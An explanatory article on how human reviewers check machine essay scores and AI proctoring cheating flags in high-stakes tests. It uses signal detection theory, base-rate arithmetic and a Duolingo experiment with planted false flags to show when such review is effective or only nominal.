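# Human review of AI-generated scores and cheating flags in high-stakes tests

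## How machine scores and cheating flags reach a human reviewer

A high-stakes test is one whose result decides something important, such as university admission, graduation, a professional licence or a visa. Organisations that run these tests now use software to score written and spoken answers and to look for signs of cheating, work that people used to do without it. Many tell test takers that a person checks the result. Whether that check is a real safeguard or a formality depends mostly on when the person enters the process and what information they have at that point.

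### Scoring

A constructed response is an answer that the test taker writes or speaks rather than picks from a list. An automated scoring engine is software that predicts the score a human would give such an answer. *Validity Arguments for Constructed Response Scoring Using Generative Artificial Intelligence Applications* (Casabianca, McCaffrey and colleagues, 2024) explains how developers build one. The paper comes from ETS (Educational Testing Service), which runs the GRE, an American test for admission to graduate school. First, trained raters score a large sample of answers against a written guide, called a rubric. Developers then choose measurable features, such as grammar, style and organisation for an essay, or words per minute and average pause length for speech. Finally, they fit a statistical model that predicts the raters' scores from those features. A newer method is to give a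 large language model the answer and the rubric and prompt it for a score. This method doesn't fit the scores to human ratings unless the developer has trained the model further on them.

So the usual scoring engine is built to predict a rater's judgement, which is not quite the same as the quality of the writing. If the raters shared a blind spot, the engine will probably have it too, and comparing its scores with theirs won't reveal it.

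Ellis Page and his colleagues built the first essay-scoring program in 1966, according to *The Rise of Artificial Intelligence in Educational Measurement*, a survey by Bulut, Beiting-Parrish and colleagues (2024). Admissions tests adopted machine scoring cautiously. ETS recounts that in 2004 its researcher Brent Bridgeman proposed running the company's engine, e-rater, in the background while a human scored each GRE essay. Under the procedure that Ramineni, Trapani and colleagues (2014) describe, the human score stands if e-rater's score is close enough to it. Otherwise, a second human reads the essay, and the test taker gets the average of the two human scores. The e-rater score only determines whether a second human reads the essay. The first rater's score and e-rater's can differ because the rater was tired or because something in the essay caused the engine to misscore it.

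Breyer, Rupp and Bridgeman (2017), in *Implementing a Contributory Scoring Approach for the GRE Analytical Writing Section*, argued for combining the human and machine scores into the reported score. They compared six ways of computing that score on six samples of essays. Under this design, an engine error affects the reported score, although the human score reduces the effect.

Other programmes let the engine score every answer alone and have people read only some of them. US states such as Texas and Massachusetts moved their school tests towards this arrangement from 2023. Much then depends on routing, the rule that decides which machine-scored answers a human also reads. A programme might route a random sample, the answers on which the engine is least certain, or both. A random sample lets the programme measure how well the engine is doing, but it doesn't correct errors in answers outside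 the sample. Routing uncertain cases can correct individual scores if the engine tends to be uncertain when it is wrong, but it misses answers that the engine scores confidently and wrongly. Engines also can't sensibly score some answers, for instance because they are in the wrong language, off topic or copied from the question. Casabianca and colleagues want the engine either to flag these for hand scoring or to give them the score they deserve, which is likely to be zero.

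In the arrangement with the least human review, no human reads a test taker's answers until someone complains. A rescore is a new score that a human gives after the results are out, either on request or because a rule requires it. Rescoring costs the programme little because few people ask for it, but it relies on test takers to detect errors, and they often can't see how their score was decided.

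### Cheating flags

A proctor watches a test session, live or on video, and decides whether the test taker broke the rules. Online exams were already spreading before 2020, and the pandemic then pushed institutions to adopt them quickly. Bulut and colleagues attribute the appeal of proctoring software to staffing needs, because online exams offer more chances to cheat and so require more proctors for the same number of test takers.

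A typical session begins with an identity check, in which the software compares a webcam picture with an identity document. During the exam, the software counts the faces in view, estimates where the test taker is looking, searches the image for forbidden objects and detects background voices. It may also repeat the identity check. Some systems also analyse typing or log web traffic. When one of these measurements looks unusual, for example because a second face appears or the test taker looks away from the screen for a long time, the system raises an alert, called a flag or signal, that the session may involve cheating.

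Software can also flag text. On the Duolingo English Test, an online test taken mostly for university admission, it compares each written answer with internet content and with answers from past sessions. *Responsible AI for Test Equity and Quality* (Burstein, LaFlair and colleagues, 2024) reports that proctors see the matching source with the overlapping words highlighted. Most of these researchers work for Duolingo, so their account describes how the company means the system to work.

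Then a person upholds or dismisses the flag. A live proctor can step in during the exam, while Duolingo's proctors review each session afterwards. Elsewhere, the first reviewer passes the case to a teacher or misconduct committee, who may see much less of the session than the reviewer did. For a while, some companies also sold proctoring without having their own staff review the sessions. ProctorU stopped selling it in 2021.

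A gaze tracker can register that someone looked to the left for some time, but the reviewer has to infer whether they were thinking or reading notes. Bulut and colleagues repeat Kim and others' (2016) warning about this step: data can show that behaviour is statistically improbable, but that is not the same as proof against an individual.

### What can go wrong, and who would know

Scores can be too high or too low, and decisions about cheating can also be wrong in two ways. A false positive is a flag on an honest test taker, and a false negative is cheating that raised no flag or whose flag a reviewer dismissed.

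| Error | Who it harms | Who could notice |
|---|---|---|
| Score too low | The test taker, who may lose a place, a licence or a visa | The test taker, if the score looks odd beside their other results; anyone who rereads the answer |
| Score too high | Rival candidates, and the institution that trusts the score | Someone who rereads the answer; the test taker has no reason to ask |
| False positive | The honest test taker, who faces delay, a cancelled score or a misconduct record | The test taker, who knows the truth but may have no way to prove it; the reviewer |
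| False negative | Honest candidates, and the institution that trusts the score | The cheat, who will keep quiet; a reviewer, but only one who looks beyond the flags or examines them well |

Complaints therefore reveal some of the errors that hurt test takers but almost none of those that favour them. A programme that judged its scoring engine by appeals would learn very little about scores that are too high.

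A reviewer who opens only flagged sessions can't find cheating that raised no flag. Reviewing every session may not find it either. In an experiment by Bergmans and others (2021), described by Bulut and colleagues, thirty students took a proctored exam and the researchers asked six of them to cheat. The software flagged none of the six, and people who reviewed the recordings caught one. The study is tiny and concerns one product, but it is a reason not to assume that a human with the full video will see what the software missed.

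Some errors show up only when someone compares groups across many cases, so a reviewer who handles one essay or one video at a time can't see them. Yoder-Himes and others (2022), also cited in Bulut and colleagues' survey, found that one proctoring program was significantly more likely to flag women with darker skin than men or lighter-skinned women. In a 2021 US education department competition on scoring school reading tests, the best engines agreed with human raters nearly as well as the raters agreed with each other. Yet on one question, the entrants' machine scores for pupils still learning English differed from the human scores by 0.18 of a standard deviation on average, a gap large enough to call for investigation. A second competition, on mathematics answers, found no such bias in any major group.

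How many flags are false depends partly on the base rate, the share of all sessions in which cheating occurs, which no programme observes directly. A programme can measure its rejection rate, the share of machine flags that reviewers dismiss. But this rate is hard to interpret on its own, because reviewers who dismiss half the flags may be correcting a poor detector or clearing people who cheated.

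### What a reviewer needs to change an outcome

*On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues, 2024) argues that a person overseeing a machine is effective only if they have the power to make a relevant difference, sufficient knowledge of the situation, enough control over their own attention and actions, and intentions that suit the role. The reasoning is that a person can reliably prevent a harm only if some action would prevent it, they know which one and when, they are able to carry it out, and they want to. This argument is conceptual and has no experiment behind it. The paper also deliberately leaves "sufficient" open because it varies with the setting, so an exam board can't use the definition to decide how many minutes a reviewer should spend on a video.

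For someone reviewing scores or flags, these conditions come down to independent evidence, time, authority and willingness to disagree.

Independent evidence is relevant evidence that the machine did not use to reach its output. This requirement is stricter than that of Sterz and colleagues. It also differs slightly from that of the Global Privacy Assembly (2025), a body of privacy regulators, which wants the reviewer to have all the information relevant to the decision. A reviewer could have all the information the software had and still only repeat its inference. A proctor who sees only the clip that set off a gaze flag, for example, can add little to what the tracker registered. The rest of the recording, a view of the desk or the test taker's own explanation might settle the matter. Independent evidence is easier to find in essay scoring. The human and the engine have the same text, but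 a reader can judge whether the argument makes sense, which an engine that measures grammar and vocabulary does not do. Duolingo's plagiarism display is an intermediate case. The matching passage is the machine's own evidence, but a proctor can read it and decide whether it shows a memorised essay or a harmless stock phrase.

The order in which reviewers see information also matters. Sterz and colleagues cite research on anchoring, which found that people who see a machine's output first tend to notice whatever fits it. One remedy is to have reviewers form their own judgment before they see the output. In testing, this is called blind second scoring, where the second reader scores the answer without seeing the first score. It also guards against automation bias, which means accepting a machine's output despite available evidence that it is wrong. This bias is strongest with systems that usually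 work, because it is quite rational to pay less attention to them.

How much time a reviewer needs depends on the judgement. *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), a paper from the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees privacy in the EU's own institutions, notes that confirming that a photograph shows a person driving is quicker than deciding whether it shows a traffic offence. Similarly, a proctor can confirm that a test taker looked away more quickly than they can decide why. The EDPS's *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)* (2026), which EU institutions can use to assess themselves, suggests a cap on cases per shift, no other duties during review, and rest periods for people who make high-stakes decisions.

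A reviewer has authority when their disagreement changes the result. Sterz and colleagues call controls that only seem to do something "pseudo-options". One of the EDPS's examples comes from school exams in 2020, when the regulator Ofqual adjusted British pupils' GCSE and A-level grades with an algorithm based on their schools' past results. About 40% of students received lower grades than their teachers had predicted. Ofqual's external advisory group had no power to change how the algorithm was applied. By contrast, advisers in Polish job centres had formal power between 2014 and 2019 to override the category that a profiling system gave each job seeker, but some local managers discouraged or forbade them from using it.

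Even a reviewer with all of this may not want to disagree. Under Robodebt, Australia's automated scheme for recovering welfare overpayments, staff were responsible for checking the debt notices. Their targets rewarded volume, and according to EDPS many processed the notices without a proper review. Small inconveniences could have a similar effect. Sterz and colleagues suspect that some people will agree with the machine against their better judgement if overriding it means writing a report and agreeing means pressing a button. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) discusses the same four conditions and adds that motivating, satisfying work may make good intentions more likely, though it can't remove a conflict of interest.

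Effective review, then, is review in which these conditions hold well enough for the person to correct a wrong outcome. Nominal review exists on paper but lacks the evidence, time, authority or willingness to change anything. The line between them is blurry, since each condition comes in degrees, and one reviewer can fall on both sides of it: a proctor with the whole recording may be well placed to dismiss a mistaken gaze flag and still have no way of testing a bare suspicion score. Effective review has limits too. The Global Privacy Assembly stresses that oversight is not an adequate remedy for a fundamentally flawed system. (What the law counts as human involvement is a separate matter from whether the involvement works.)

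When a reviewer agrees with the machine every time, an observer may not be able to tell whether the reviewer is approving its decisions without checking them or the machine is very accurate. EDPS's checklist proposes testing this by inserting artificial errors into the work at regular intervals, where this harms nobody, and recording how accurately and quickly reviewers respond. Casabianca and colleagues describe much the same check for human essay raters, in which a programme mixes answers that experts have already scored into the ordinary workload and counts how often a rater misses the right score.

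## What review can catch in theory: base rates, sensitivity and independent evidence

Planted errors are useful because the programme knows the right answer to them. If it knew whether every flag was true, it could sort a proctor's decisions into four groups: true flags upheld, true flags dismissed, false flags upheld and false flags dismissed. Signal detection theory, which statisticians and psychologists developed in the early 1950s, summarises these decisions in two numbers. One measures how well the proctor tells true flags from false ones, and the other measures how readily the proctor upholds flags, whether true or false.

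### Sensitivity and the criterion

The hit rate is the share of true flags that a reviewer upholds. The false-alarm rate is the share of false flags that they uphold. The theory assumes that each case leaves the reviewer with some impression of guilt, which varies at random but tends to be stronger when the test taker really cheated. In the simplest version, the impressions from honest and dishonest sessions follow two normal curves with the same spread. Sensitivity, or d′, is the distance between the peaks of the two curves in standard deviations:

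d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

Here z converts a share into a position on the normal curve, so z(50%) is 0, z(84%) is about 1 and z(16%) is about −1. A reviewer who upholds true and false flags at the same rate has a d′ of zero, however many flags they dismiss.

The criterion, c, is how strong the impression must be before the reviewer upholds the flag. Its zero point lies midway between the two peaks:

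c = −½ × [z(hit rate) + z(false-alarm rate)]

A negative c means that the reviewer upholds flags readily, and a positive c means that they want more evidence.

A hypothetical proctor who upholds 90% of true flags and 30% of false ones has a d′ of 1.28 + 0.52, or about 1.8, and a c of about −0.4. Suppose the programme then tells its proctors to uphold only clear cases, and this proctor starts upholding just 10% of false flags. If the instruction has changed only the criterion, the proctor will also uphold only 70% of true flags. The proctor now wrongly upholds fewer flags against honest people and misses more cheats, but d′ is still 1.8, so the proctor is no better at telling the two groups apart.

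An accuracy figure can completely hide this trade-off. In a queue with equal numbers of true and false flags, the proctor decides 80% of cases correctly both before and after the instruction. *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (2026) criticizes research on AI-assisted decisions for this problem. Evaluations often report accuracy and how often people agree with the machine, but neither figure shows whether the system's design has changed how much evidence people demand.

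Where the criterion ought to be is partly a question of values. In the theory, the best policy is to uphold a flag when the evidence is at least β times as likely to come from a cheat as from an honest person, where

β = (odds that the person is honest) × (cost of upholding a false flag ÷ cost of dismissing a true one)

An exam board that thinks a wrongful accusation is ten times as bad as a missed cheat should want a strict criterion. But strictness can't make up for poor sensitivity, which improves with things like better evidence, more time and training.

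Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, use this theory to analyse how people detect inaccurate and unfair AI outputs, so the thing to detect is the AI's error. For scores, a hit is then a wrong score that the reader corrects, and a false alarm is a right score that the reader changes. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) distinguishes between whether the overseer can access the relevant cues in time and whether the overseer notices them. The distinction matters in proctoring because training may help a proctor who overlooks a phone at the edge of the picture, but it can't help if the camera never showed the phone.

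Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AI advice*, estimated sensitivity and criterion from ten existing datasets in which people received AI advice on tasks such as judging skin lesions, deepfake videos and fake hotel reviews. People could not tell correct advice from incorrect advice well enough to make full use of it. In four of the datasets, some participants also saw an explanation of the AI's judgement, but this did not consistently affect their sensitivity. None of the tasks involved exams, but the result is a reason to doubt that proctors will review flags better simply because the software shows why it raised them.

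### What the base rate does to upheld flags

An invented example shows how much the results depend on how many people cheat. A programme runs 10,000 sessions, and test takers copy in 2% of them. The software flags 80% of the sessions with copying and 1% of the honest ones. The lenient proctor from before dismisses 70% of false flags and 10% of true ones. In the right-hand column, only the copying rate changes, to 0.2%.

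| Invented example, 10,000 sessions | 2% copy | 0.2% copy |
|---|---|---|
| Sessions with copying | 200 | 20 |
| True flags | 160 | 16 |
| False flags | 98 | 100 |
| True flags upheld | 144 | 14 |
| False flags upheld | 29 | 30 |
| Share of upheld flags that are wrong | 17% | 68% |
| Rejection rate | 33% | 62% |

At the higher base rate, review reduces the share of flags that are wrong from 38% to 17%. At the lower base rate, about two thirds of the people whose flags the proctor upholds are innocent, even though the software and the proctor are just as accurate. The number of true flags falls by nine tenths, but the number of false flags hardly changes because nearly everyone is honest in both cases.

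Multiplying odds gives the same result. At a base rate of 2%, the odds that a given test taker copied are 1 to 49. A flag is 80 times as likely in a session with copying as in an honest one, so it raises the odds to about 1.6 to 1. The proctor is three times as likely to uphold a true flag as a false one, so a decision to uphold raises the odds to about 4.9 to 1. At a base rate of 0.2%, the odds start at 1 to 499 and reach roughly 1 to 2 after the proctor upholds the flag.

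Stricter instructions wouldn't solve the problem in the low-base-rate programme. If the proctor upheld 70% of true flags and 10% of false ones, 47% of upheld flags would still be wrong. To cut that share to 5% while upholding 90% of true flags, the proctor would have to dismiss more than 99% of false ones, which requires a d′ of about 3.7, twice this proctor's.

The proctor treats each kind of flag the same way in both columns, but the rejection rate rises from 33% to 62% because fewer people are cheating. A programme that saw this rise might wrongly conclude that its software had got worse or that its proctors had become more careful.

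The proctor cannot catch copyists who raise no flag. At the 2% base rate, 40 of the 200 copyists raise no flag, and the proctor dismisses the flags on another 16. Even a reviewer who judged every flag correctly could catch at most 160.

### When two checks are less than two

The example uses the proctor's error rate on sessions that the software had already flagged. Using their error rate on ordinary sessions instead would understate how many honest people are wrongly accused. For instance, if the proctor would wrongly suspect 2% of all honest test takers, multiplying this by the software's 1% would suggest that only 0.02% of honest people fail both checks. That is about two people in the example, compared with 29 in the table.

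The multiplication works only if the errors are independent, meaning that the proctor is no more likely to be wrong about a session that the software got wrong than about any other. If a and b are the two error rates and r is the correlation between the errors, then

share of cases both get wrong = ab + r√[a(1 − a)b(1 − b)]

With a at 1% and b at 2%, a correlation of 0.2 raises the share fifteenfold, from 0.02% to 0.3%, and produces the 29 wrongful decisions. When errors are rare, even a modest correlation can remove most of the protection that a second check seems to offer.

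A reviewer tends to make the same errors as the software when both use the same data. If a proctor sees only the clip behind a gaze flag, whatever caused a false flag may well mislead the proctor too. Coghlan, Miller and Paterson (2020), in *Good Proctor or "Big Brother"?*, point out that some flags are relatively easy to check, such as one for another person replacing the test taker, while flags for faint voices or slight changes in lighting are much harder. They also note that if software is supposed to detect more than a careful person could from the same images, users are meant to trust it to some extent. A reviewer who has only those images can hardly check such a flag independently.

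Seeing the output first also makes the reviewer's judgment depend on it, through anchoring and by changing how much evidence the reviewer requires. Requiring less evidence after an alert can be reasonable. *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making* (2019) models a person and a machine that each have their own sensitivity. *Quantifying Retrospective Human Responsibility in Intelligent Systems* (2023) concludes from a model of this type that the person should use two criteria, with a lower threshold for reporting a signal when the machine has raised an alert. This makes sense in the example at the 2% base rate, because a flag greatly increases the odds of copying. But the reviewer then needs some evidence that the alert didn't already take into account. If a proctor becomes more suspicious because the software flagged a glance, and then upholds the flag because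 of that glance, the proctor has counted the glance twice.

Hiding the machine's output from reviewers removes its direct influence, but people and machines may still fail on the same cases because those cases are hard. Even one person's repeated attempts aren't independent. The conference abstract *Deterministic miss errors in visual search are due to the target* describes an experiment in which participants searched the same displays twice. For one type of display, they missed the same target both times in 12.8% of cases, compared with the 6.8% expected by chance.

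Berger and colleagues' data show that human errors can also be related to an AI's. They compared ordinary AI advice with a system in which one person and the AI judge a case separately and, if they disagree, a second person who hasn't seen the AI's answer decides. GRE essay scoring has much the same design. Across more than 41,000 recorded decisions, the system with separate judgements was about 4.5 percentage points more accurate on average than AI advice. But when the first person and the AI disagreed, the second person sided with the AI 71% of the time when it was right, and rejected its answer only 47% of the time when it was wrong and the first person was right. If human errors had been unrelated to the AI's, the second person should have done at least as well on the cases that the AI got wrong.

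By contrast, people who received the AI's advice tended to keep their initial answers. Those who were initially right rejected wrong advice 80% of the time, but those who were initially wrong accepted right advice only 34% of the time. So separate judgement caught fewer of the AI's mistakes but gave better decisions overall, because the AI was right in 77% of cases. Reviewers who stick to their own view have some appeal for a programme that uses them mainly to stop wrongful accusations. But the 80% figure probably doesn't apply to a proctor who learns of the flag before forming any view of the session.

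### Missing what is rare

The calculations so far use a fixed hit rate for the reviewer, but that rate can fall when there is little to find. *Rare targets are often missed in visual search* (Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner, 2005) reported that people searching images become much less accurate when the target is rare. In an artificial baggage-screening task cited in *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*, the share of targets that viewers missed rose fourfold when the share of bags containing a target fell from 50% to 1%. Psychologists call this the low-prevalence effect.

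Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, tested whether experts miss more cases in their real work when those cases are rare. Over nine months, they slipped 100 mammograms into the ordinary workload of 14 radiologists at a large hospital. Fifty had visible signs of cancer, and fifty came from women with no evidence of cancer for at least two more years. This raised the share of cases with cancer only from about 0.3% to about 1%, and no radiologist reported recognising a test case. Nine months after the last of these readings, six of the radiologists read all 100 mammograms in a laboratory session, where half the cases had cancer. They missed 12% of the cancers, compared with the 30% that the 14 radiologists had missed in the clinic. Of the 15 cancers missed in the clinic, seven were found by all six laboratory readers.

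Rarity wasn't the only difference between the laboratory and the clinic. In the laboratory, the radiologists knew that they were in an experiment and that no patient's treatment depended on their answers. Evans and colleagues argue that motivation should, if anything, have been higher in the clinic. They also explain that a perfect version of the study is impossible because radiologists would notice at once if half their ordinary patients had cancer.

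Most researchers attribute the effect to a shift in the criterion, which is the amount of evidence people require before they report a target. When targets are rare, people require more evidence, so misses rise and false alarms usually fall. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. Rarity moved the criterion by 1.8 standard deviations on average and had no reliable effect on sensitivity. Professionals did not differ reliably from novices. The true shift may be smaller, because small studies reported larger effects than big ones, which can be a sign of publication bias.

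The mammogram study fits this account only partly. False positives were 20% in the clinic and 27% in the laboratory, a difference that could be chance. The miss and false-positive rates give a sensitivity (d′) of about 1.4 in the clinic and 1.8 in the laboratory, so the radiologists may also have been worse at telling cancers from healthy tissue during ordinary work. These estimates are tentative because they use pooled rates from different sets of readers. Inattention is one possible reason for the lower sensitivity. Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026), in *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, studied 60 people searching for rare or common targets and attribute most misses of rare ones to wandering attention. If they are right, rest breaks might help proctors more than reminders to be vigilant.

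Rare items in a category can also be much harder to find than common ones. *The Ultra-Rare-Item Effect* analyses millions of searches in a smartphone game about airport security. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*, players spotted 92% of the illegal items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time. A proctor who often catches people with phones might similarly overlook an unusual method of cheating.

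How far this applies to test review depends on what the reviewer is looking for. A proctor who watches every session from start to finish is in much the same position as the radiologists, because nearly all sessions involve no cheating. In the invented example with a 2% base rate, however, 62% of flags are true, so a proctor who opens only flagged sessions sees cheating more often than false flags. If the software were very accurate, false flags would become so rare that the proctor might start to miss them, which would lead to wrongful accusations rather than missed cheats. Someone who checks the scores of an engine that is nearly always right could miss errors in the same way. Blind second scoring should largely avoid this problem, because the reader scores the answer without looking for errors.

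Another reason for caution is that Caruso and colleagues found a larger shift in experiments where people were told after each trial whether they were right, which proctors can seldom find out. Without feedback, the effect can reverse in tasks where people sort items into categories, so that people begin to count milder cases as examples of a category when real examples become rarer. Caruso and colleagues also cite a study of matching unfamiliar faces, a task close to an identity check, in which the low-prevalence effect appeared only when participants received feedback. So a proctor who rarely sees real cheating might miss it, or might begin to treat harmless fidgeting as cheating. The experiments don't show which is more likely in a real proctoring service.

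Simple remedies have a poor record. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) lists several that failed, including making people wait before they answer and showing them which parts of the image they hadn't looked at. Evidence on having two people search is mixed. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* recounts an earlier set of seven attempts, of which one succeeded. It used short bursts of trials with many targets and feedback, but these bursts also increased false alarms.

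Planting known targets among the real cases looks more promising. In an experiment with 102 students, Becker and colleagues compared ordinary searches, in which 10% of displays contained a target, with searches that also included 50 extra trials with feedback. For about half the students, the extra trials were planted targets scattered through the task. For the rest, they came in a single block in which half the displays had a target. Both methods helped the students find more of the real targets, and false alarms stayed below 2.2%. Airport security already projects fictitious weapons into X-ray images of bags, mainly to train and monitor screeners. But later experiments by Becker and colleagues suggest that the benefit is limited to targets that closely resemble the planted ones. If the same is true of proctors, planting only sessions with a second face in view might improve detection of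 second faces but not of memorised essays.

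## A field experiment with planted false cheating flags

In *When Machines Mislead*, Belzak, Niu and Ortmann Lee (2025) attached invented cheating alerts to old sessions of the Duolingo English Test and put those sessions back into the proctors' ordinary queue. Proctors dismissed half of the invented alerts. Duolingo then rewrote its instructions, and proctors dismissed 71% of a second batch.

### What the proctors had to judge

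People take the Duolingo English Test at home and must use the company's desktop app. Duolingo says the app helps prevent copying and pasting, so someone who wants to submit a chatbot's answer usually has to read it elsewhere and type it in. The company calls this copy-typing.

People transcribing a text tend to type in a different rhythm from people composing one. Duolingo's detector uses the timing of keystrokes to tell the two apart. According to Duolingo's *Why can't test centers catch cheating effectively*, the signs include unusual rhythm, changes in speed and pauses at odd moments, which may mean the test taker is looking at notes. When the detector finds such a pattern, it flags that part of the recording for the proctor.

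In *Build AI Systems for Discernment, Not Approval*, a talk to software engineers, Ortmann Lee (2026) puts the detector's false-positive rate at 1%. She says Duolingo made the detector conservative to protect honest test takers and that its flags are not very common. If the 1% is the share of honest sessions that get flagged, the share of flags that are wrong still depends on how common cheating is.

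A proctor can't measure typing rhythm by eye, but they can look for the text that the person was copying. The test's technical manual, *Duolingo English Test* (Naismith, Cardwell and colleagues, 2025), says that proctors have audio and video of the whole session and a recording of the computer screen. A phone or tablet also films the computer and keyboard from a second angle, which the company announced as a requirement in October 2024, before the experiment began. Another program plots where the test taker was looking. If someone's eyes keep returning to the same spot beside the screen before each burst of typing, the proctor has independent evidence, because the detector used only the keystrokes. The proctor may not see any sign of copying if the text was taped just above the screen.

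### How the researchers planted the flags

For each of two rounds, Belzak and colleagues took 170 sessions that Duolingo had already certified, meaning that proctors had passed them and the test takers had their scores. The detector had found no copy-typing in these sessions, but the researchers added an alert to each, tied to a specific moment. Proctors then reviewed the sessions without knowing about the study. No test taker's result changed, because the scores were already out, but the proctors, like the radiologists in the mammogram study, believed that their decisions counted.

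Duolingo revised its proctoring guidelines in March 2025, between the rounds. According to Ortmann Lee, the company told proctors that an AI signal is only a preliminary alert and that the decision is theirs. It also told them to find independent evidence in the video before upholding a flag. The detector and the proctors' screens stayed the same.

These instructions address two of the conditions for effective review, authority and independent evidence. Because the company changed both at once, the experiment can't show which mattered. I can only guess that it was the evidence rule, since the proctors already had the final say.

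### What the proctors did

The table separates planted flags, which the researchers invented, from genuine flags, which the detector raised in ordinary sessions and which can also be false.

| Share of flags that proctors dismissed | Before the revision | After the revision |
|---|---|---|
| Planted flags, all test takers | 50% | 71% |
| Genuine flags | 9% | 13% |
| Planted flags, Western test takers | 68% (17 of 25) | 87% (26 of 30) |
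| Planted flags, Chinese test takers | 18% (5 of 28) | 71% (12 of 17) |
| Planted flags, Indian test takers | 40% (6 of 15) | 58% (11 of 19) |

Even before the revision, proctors dismissed planted flags more than five times as often as genuine ones, so they were not simply approving whatever the software flagged. But they upheld half of the planted flags before the revision and 29% after it.

The overall rise is unlikely to be due to chance. With 170 sessions in each round and one decision per session, a rise of 21 percentage points has a 95% confidence interval of roughly 11 to 31 points. The true interval is probably somewhat wider, because decisions by the same proctor tend to be similar.

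Ortmann Lee calls the 50% figure a strong suggestion of automation bias. That description fits if the video gave proctors a reason to doubt the flag, but in many planted sessions the only evidence against the flag may have been that nothing suspicious was visible. If most copy-typing flags are true, a proctor who upholds one just because the software raised it will usually be right. But that review adds no information beyond the flag itself, and it doesn't protect an honest person who was falsely flagged.

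The same proctors consistently scored above 90% on Duolingo's accuracy checks, according to Ortmann Lee. Proctors can score that high while upholding many false flags if most flags are true. For example, if 18 of every 100 flags are false, and proctors uphold all the true ones and half of the false ones, they decide 91 flags correctly and wrongly uphold nine.

The checks may also miss errors that most proctors share. Naismith and colleagues describe a calibration tool that gives proctors the same sessions and treats the majority's decision as correct. If most proctors trust a false flag, the tool will mark down anyone who dismisses it. Planted flags are known to be false, so decisions about them can be scored without relying on the majority.

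On 18 March 2025, after the first round and shortly before the revision, Duolingo said on its blog that its mix of AI and human review "ensures test security without false accusations". The experiment doesn't support a claim that strong. It also doesn't show that Duolingo wrongly accused half of its honest test takers, because the detector flags few of them.

An upheld flag may also go through further checks. Naismith and colleagues report that at least two proctors review every session independently, that difficult cases go to a senior proctor or manager, and that test takers can appeal some decisions within 72 hours. But according to an undated post on TOEFL Resources, a website about English tests, Duolingo staff said in an online question session that about 90% of tests were each reviewed by one proctor. The two accounts may describe different periods.

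If two proctors had to agree before upholding a flag and their errors were independent, they would have upheld 25% of the planted flags before the revision and about 8% after it. The real figures would probably be higher, because both proctors would see the same misleading alert.

### Differences between nationalities

Before the revision, proctors dismissed 68% of planted flags on Western test takers but only 18% of those on Chinese test takers. The groups are small, but a 50-point gap is hard to attribute to chance. A standard logistic test on the counts gives a p-value of about .0005, meaning that a gap at least this large would occur about 0.05% of the time if there were no real difference. Since all the planted flags were false, the review seems to have protected honest Chinese test takers much less than honest Western ones.

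Rejection rates rose in all three groups after the revision, but only the Chinese group's rise was statistically significant. In their results section, Belzak and colleagues report p = .104 for the Western group, above the usual threshold of .05. Their discussion section calls the Western rise significant, which looks like a slip. The same logistic test, applied to the counts, reproduces their Western p-value and gives about .001 for the Chinese group and .30 for the Indian group.

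With 15 Indian test takers in one round and 19 in the other, the study could have detected only a very large change, so the lack of a significant result doesn't mean that the revision had no effect on that group. Even the Chinese figures are imprecise. The 95% interval for the rejection rate runs from about 8% to 36% before the revision and from 47% to 87% after it.

The gap between the Western and Chinese groups shrank from 50 points to 16, and a 16-point gap could be chance in groups of this size. The Indian group then had the lowest rejection rate, 29 points below the Western one. Belzak and colleagues conclude that the new guidelines reduced the differences without eliminating them. The counts support that conclusion, but they don't show precisely how large the remaining differences are.

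The study also can't explain the differences. Proctors may have been biased against some nationalities. *Evaluating Fairness in AI-Assisted Remote Proctoring* (Belzak, Burstein and von Davier, 2025) had already raised this possibility. Or proctors may have believed, rightly or wrongly, that copy-typing flags were more often true for some groups, and so required less evidence. Either way, an honest person from such a group would be worse off. Requiring visible evidence in every session should leave less room for such beliefs, which might be why the rate rose most in the group where it started lowest.

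Across the three groups, the overall rejection rate rose from 41% in the first round to 74% in the second. The mix of nationalities also changed between the rounds, which would have raised the rate even if proctors had judged the same way, but only by about 6 of the 33 points. With the second round's mix, the first round's rate would have been 47%.

### Whether the revision let more cheats through

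After the revision, proctors also dismissed 13% of genuine flags, up from 9%. Belzak and colleagues present this as a trade-off between false positives and false negatives, in which the new guidelines protect more honest people but let more cheats escape. The extra dismissals may instead have been correct, because some genuine flags are also false and proctors may have become better at spotting them.

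The data can't decide between these readings, since nobody knows which genuine flags were true. The possibilities follow from a simple equation. If f is the share of genuine flags that are false, then

share of genuine flags dismissed = f × (share of false flags dismissed) + (1 − f) × (share of true flags dismissed)

Suppose that proctors never dismissed a true flag and that they dismissed real false positives as often as planted ones. Then f was 0.09 ÷ 0.50, or 18%, before the revision and 0.13 ÷ 0.71, also 18%, after it. We would expect the two values to match if the detector and the test takers stayed the same while proctors got better at dismissing false flags. Under these assumptions, wrong flags fell from about 10% of those upheld to 6% without more cheats escaping.

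The match is suggestive, but other assumptions fit the same figures:

| Assumption about genuine flags | Share that are false | True flags dismissed, before and after | Upheld flags that are wrong, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| None is false | 0% | 9%, 13% | 0%, 0% |
| One in ten is false, and proctors dismiss false ones as often as planted ones | 10% | 4%, 7% | 5%, 3% |
| Proctors dismiss no true flags, and dismiss false ones as often as planted ones | 18% | 0%, 0% | 10%, 6% |
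| Proctors dismiss no true flags, and dismiss false ones half as often as planted ones | About 36% | 0%, 0% | 30%, 27% |

If none of the genuine flags is false, the revision only made proctors' decisions on them worse, because they wrongly dismissed 40 more in every thousand. If one in ten is false, proctors wrongly upheld about 21 fewer in every thousand and wrongly dismissed about 19 more. That exchange is worthwhile if a wrongful accusation is the worse error.

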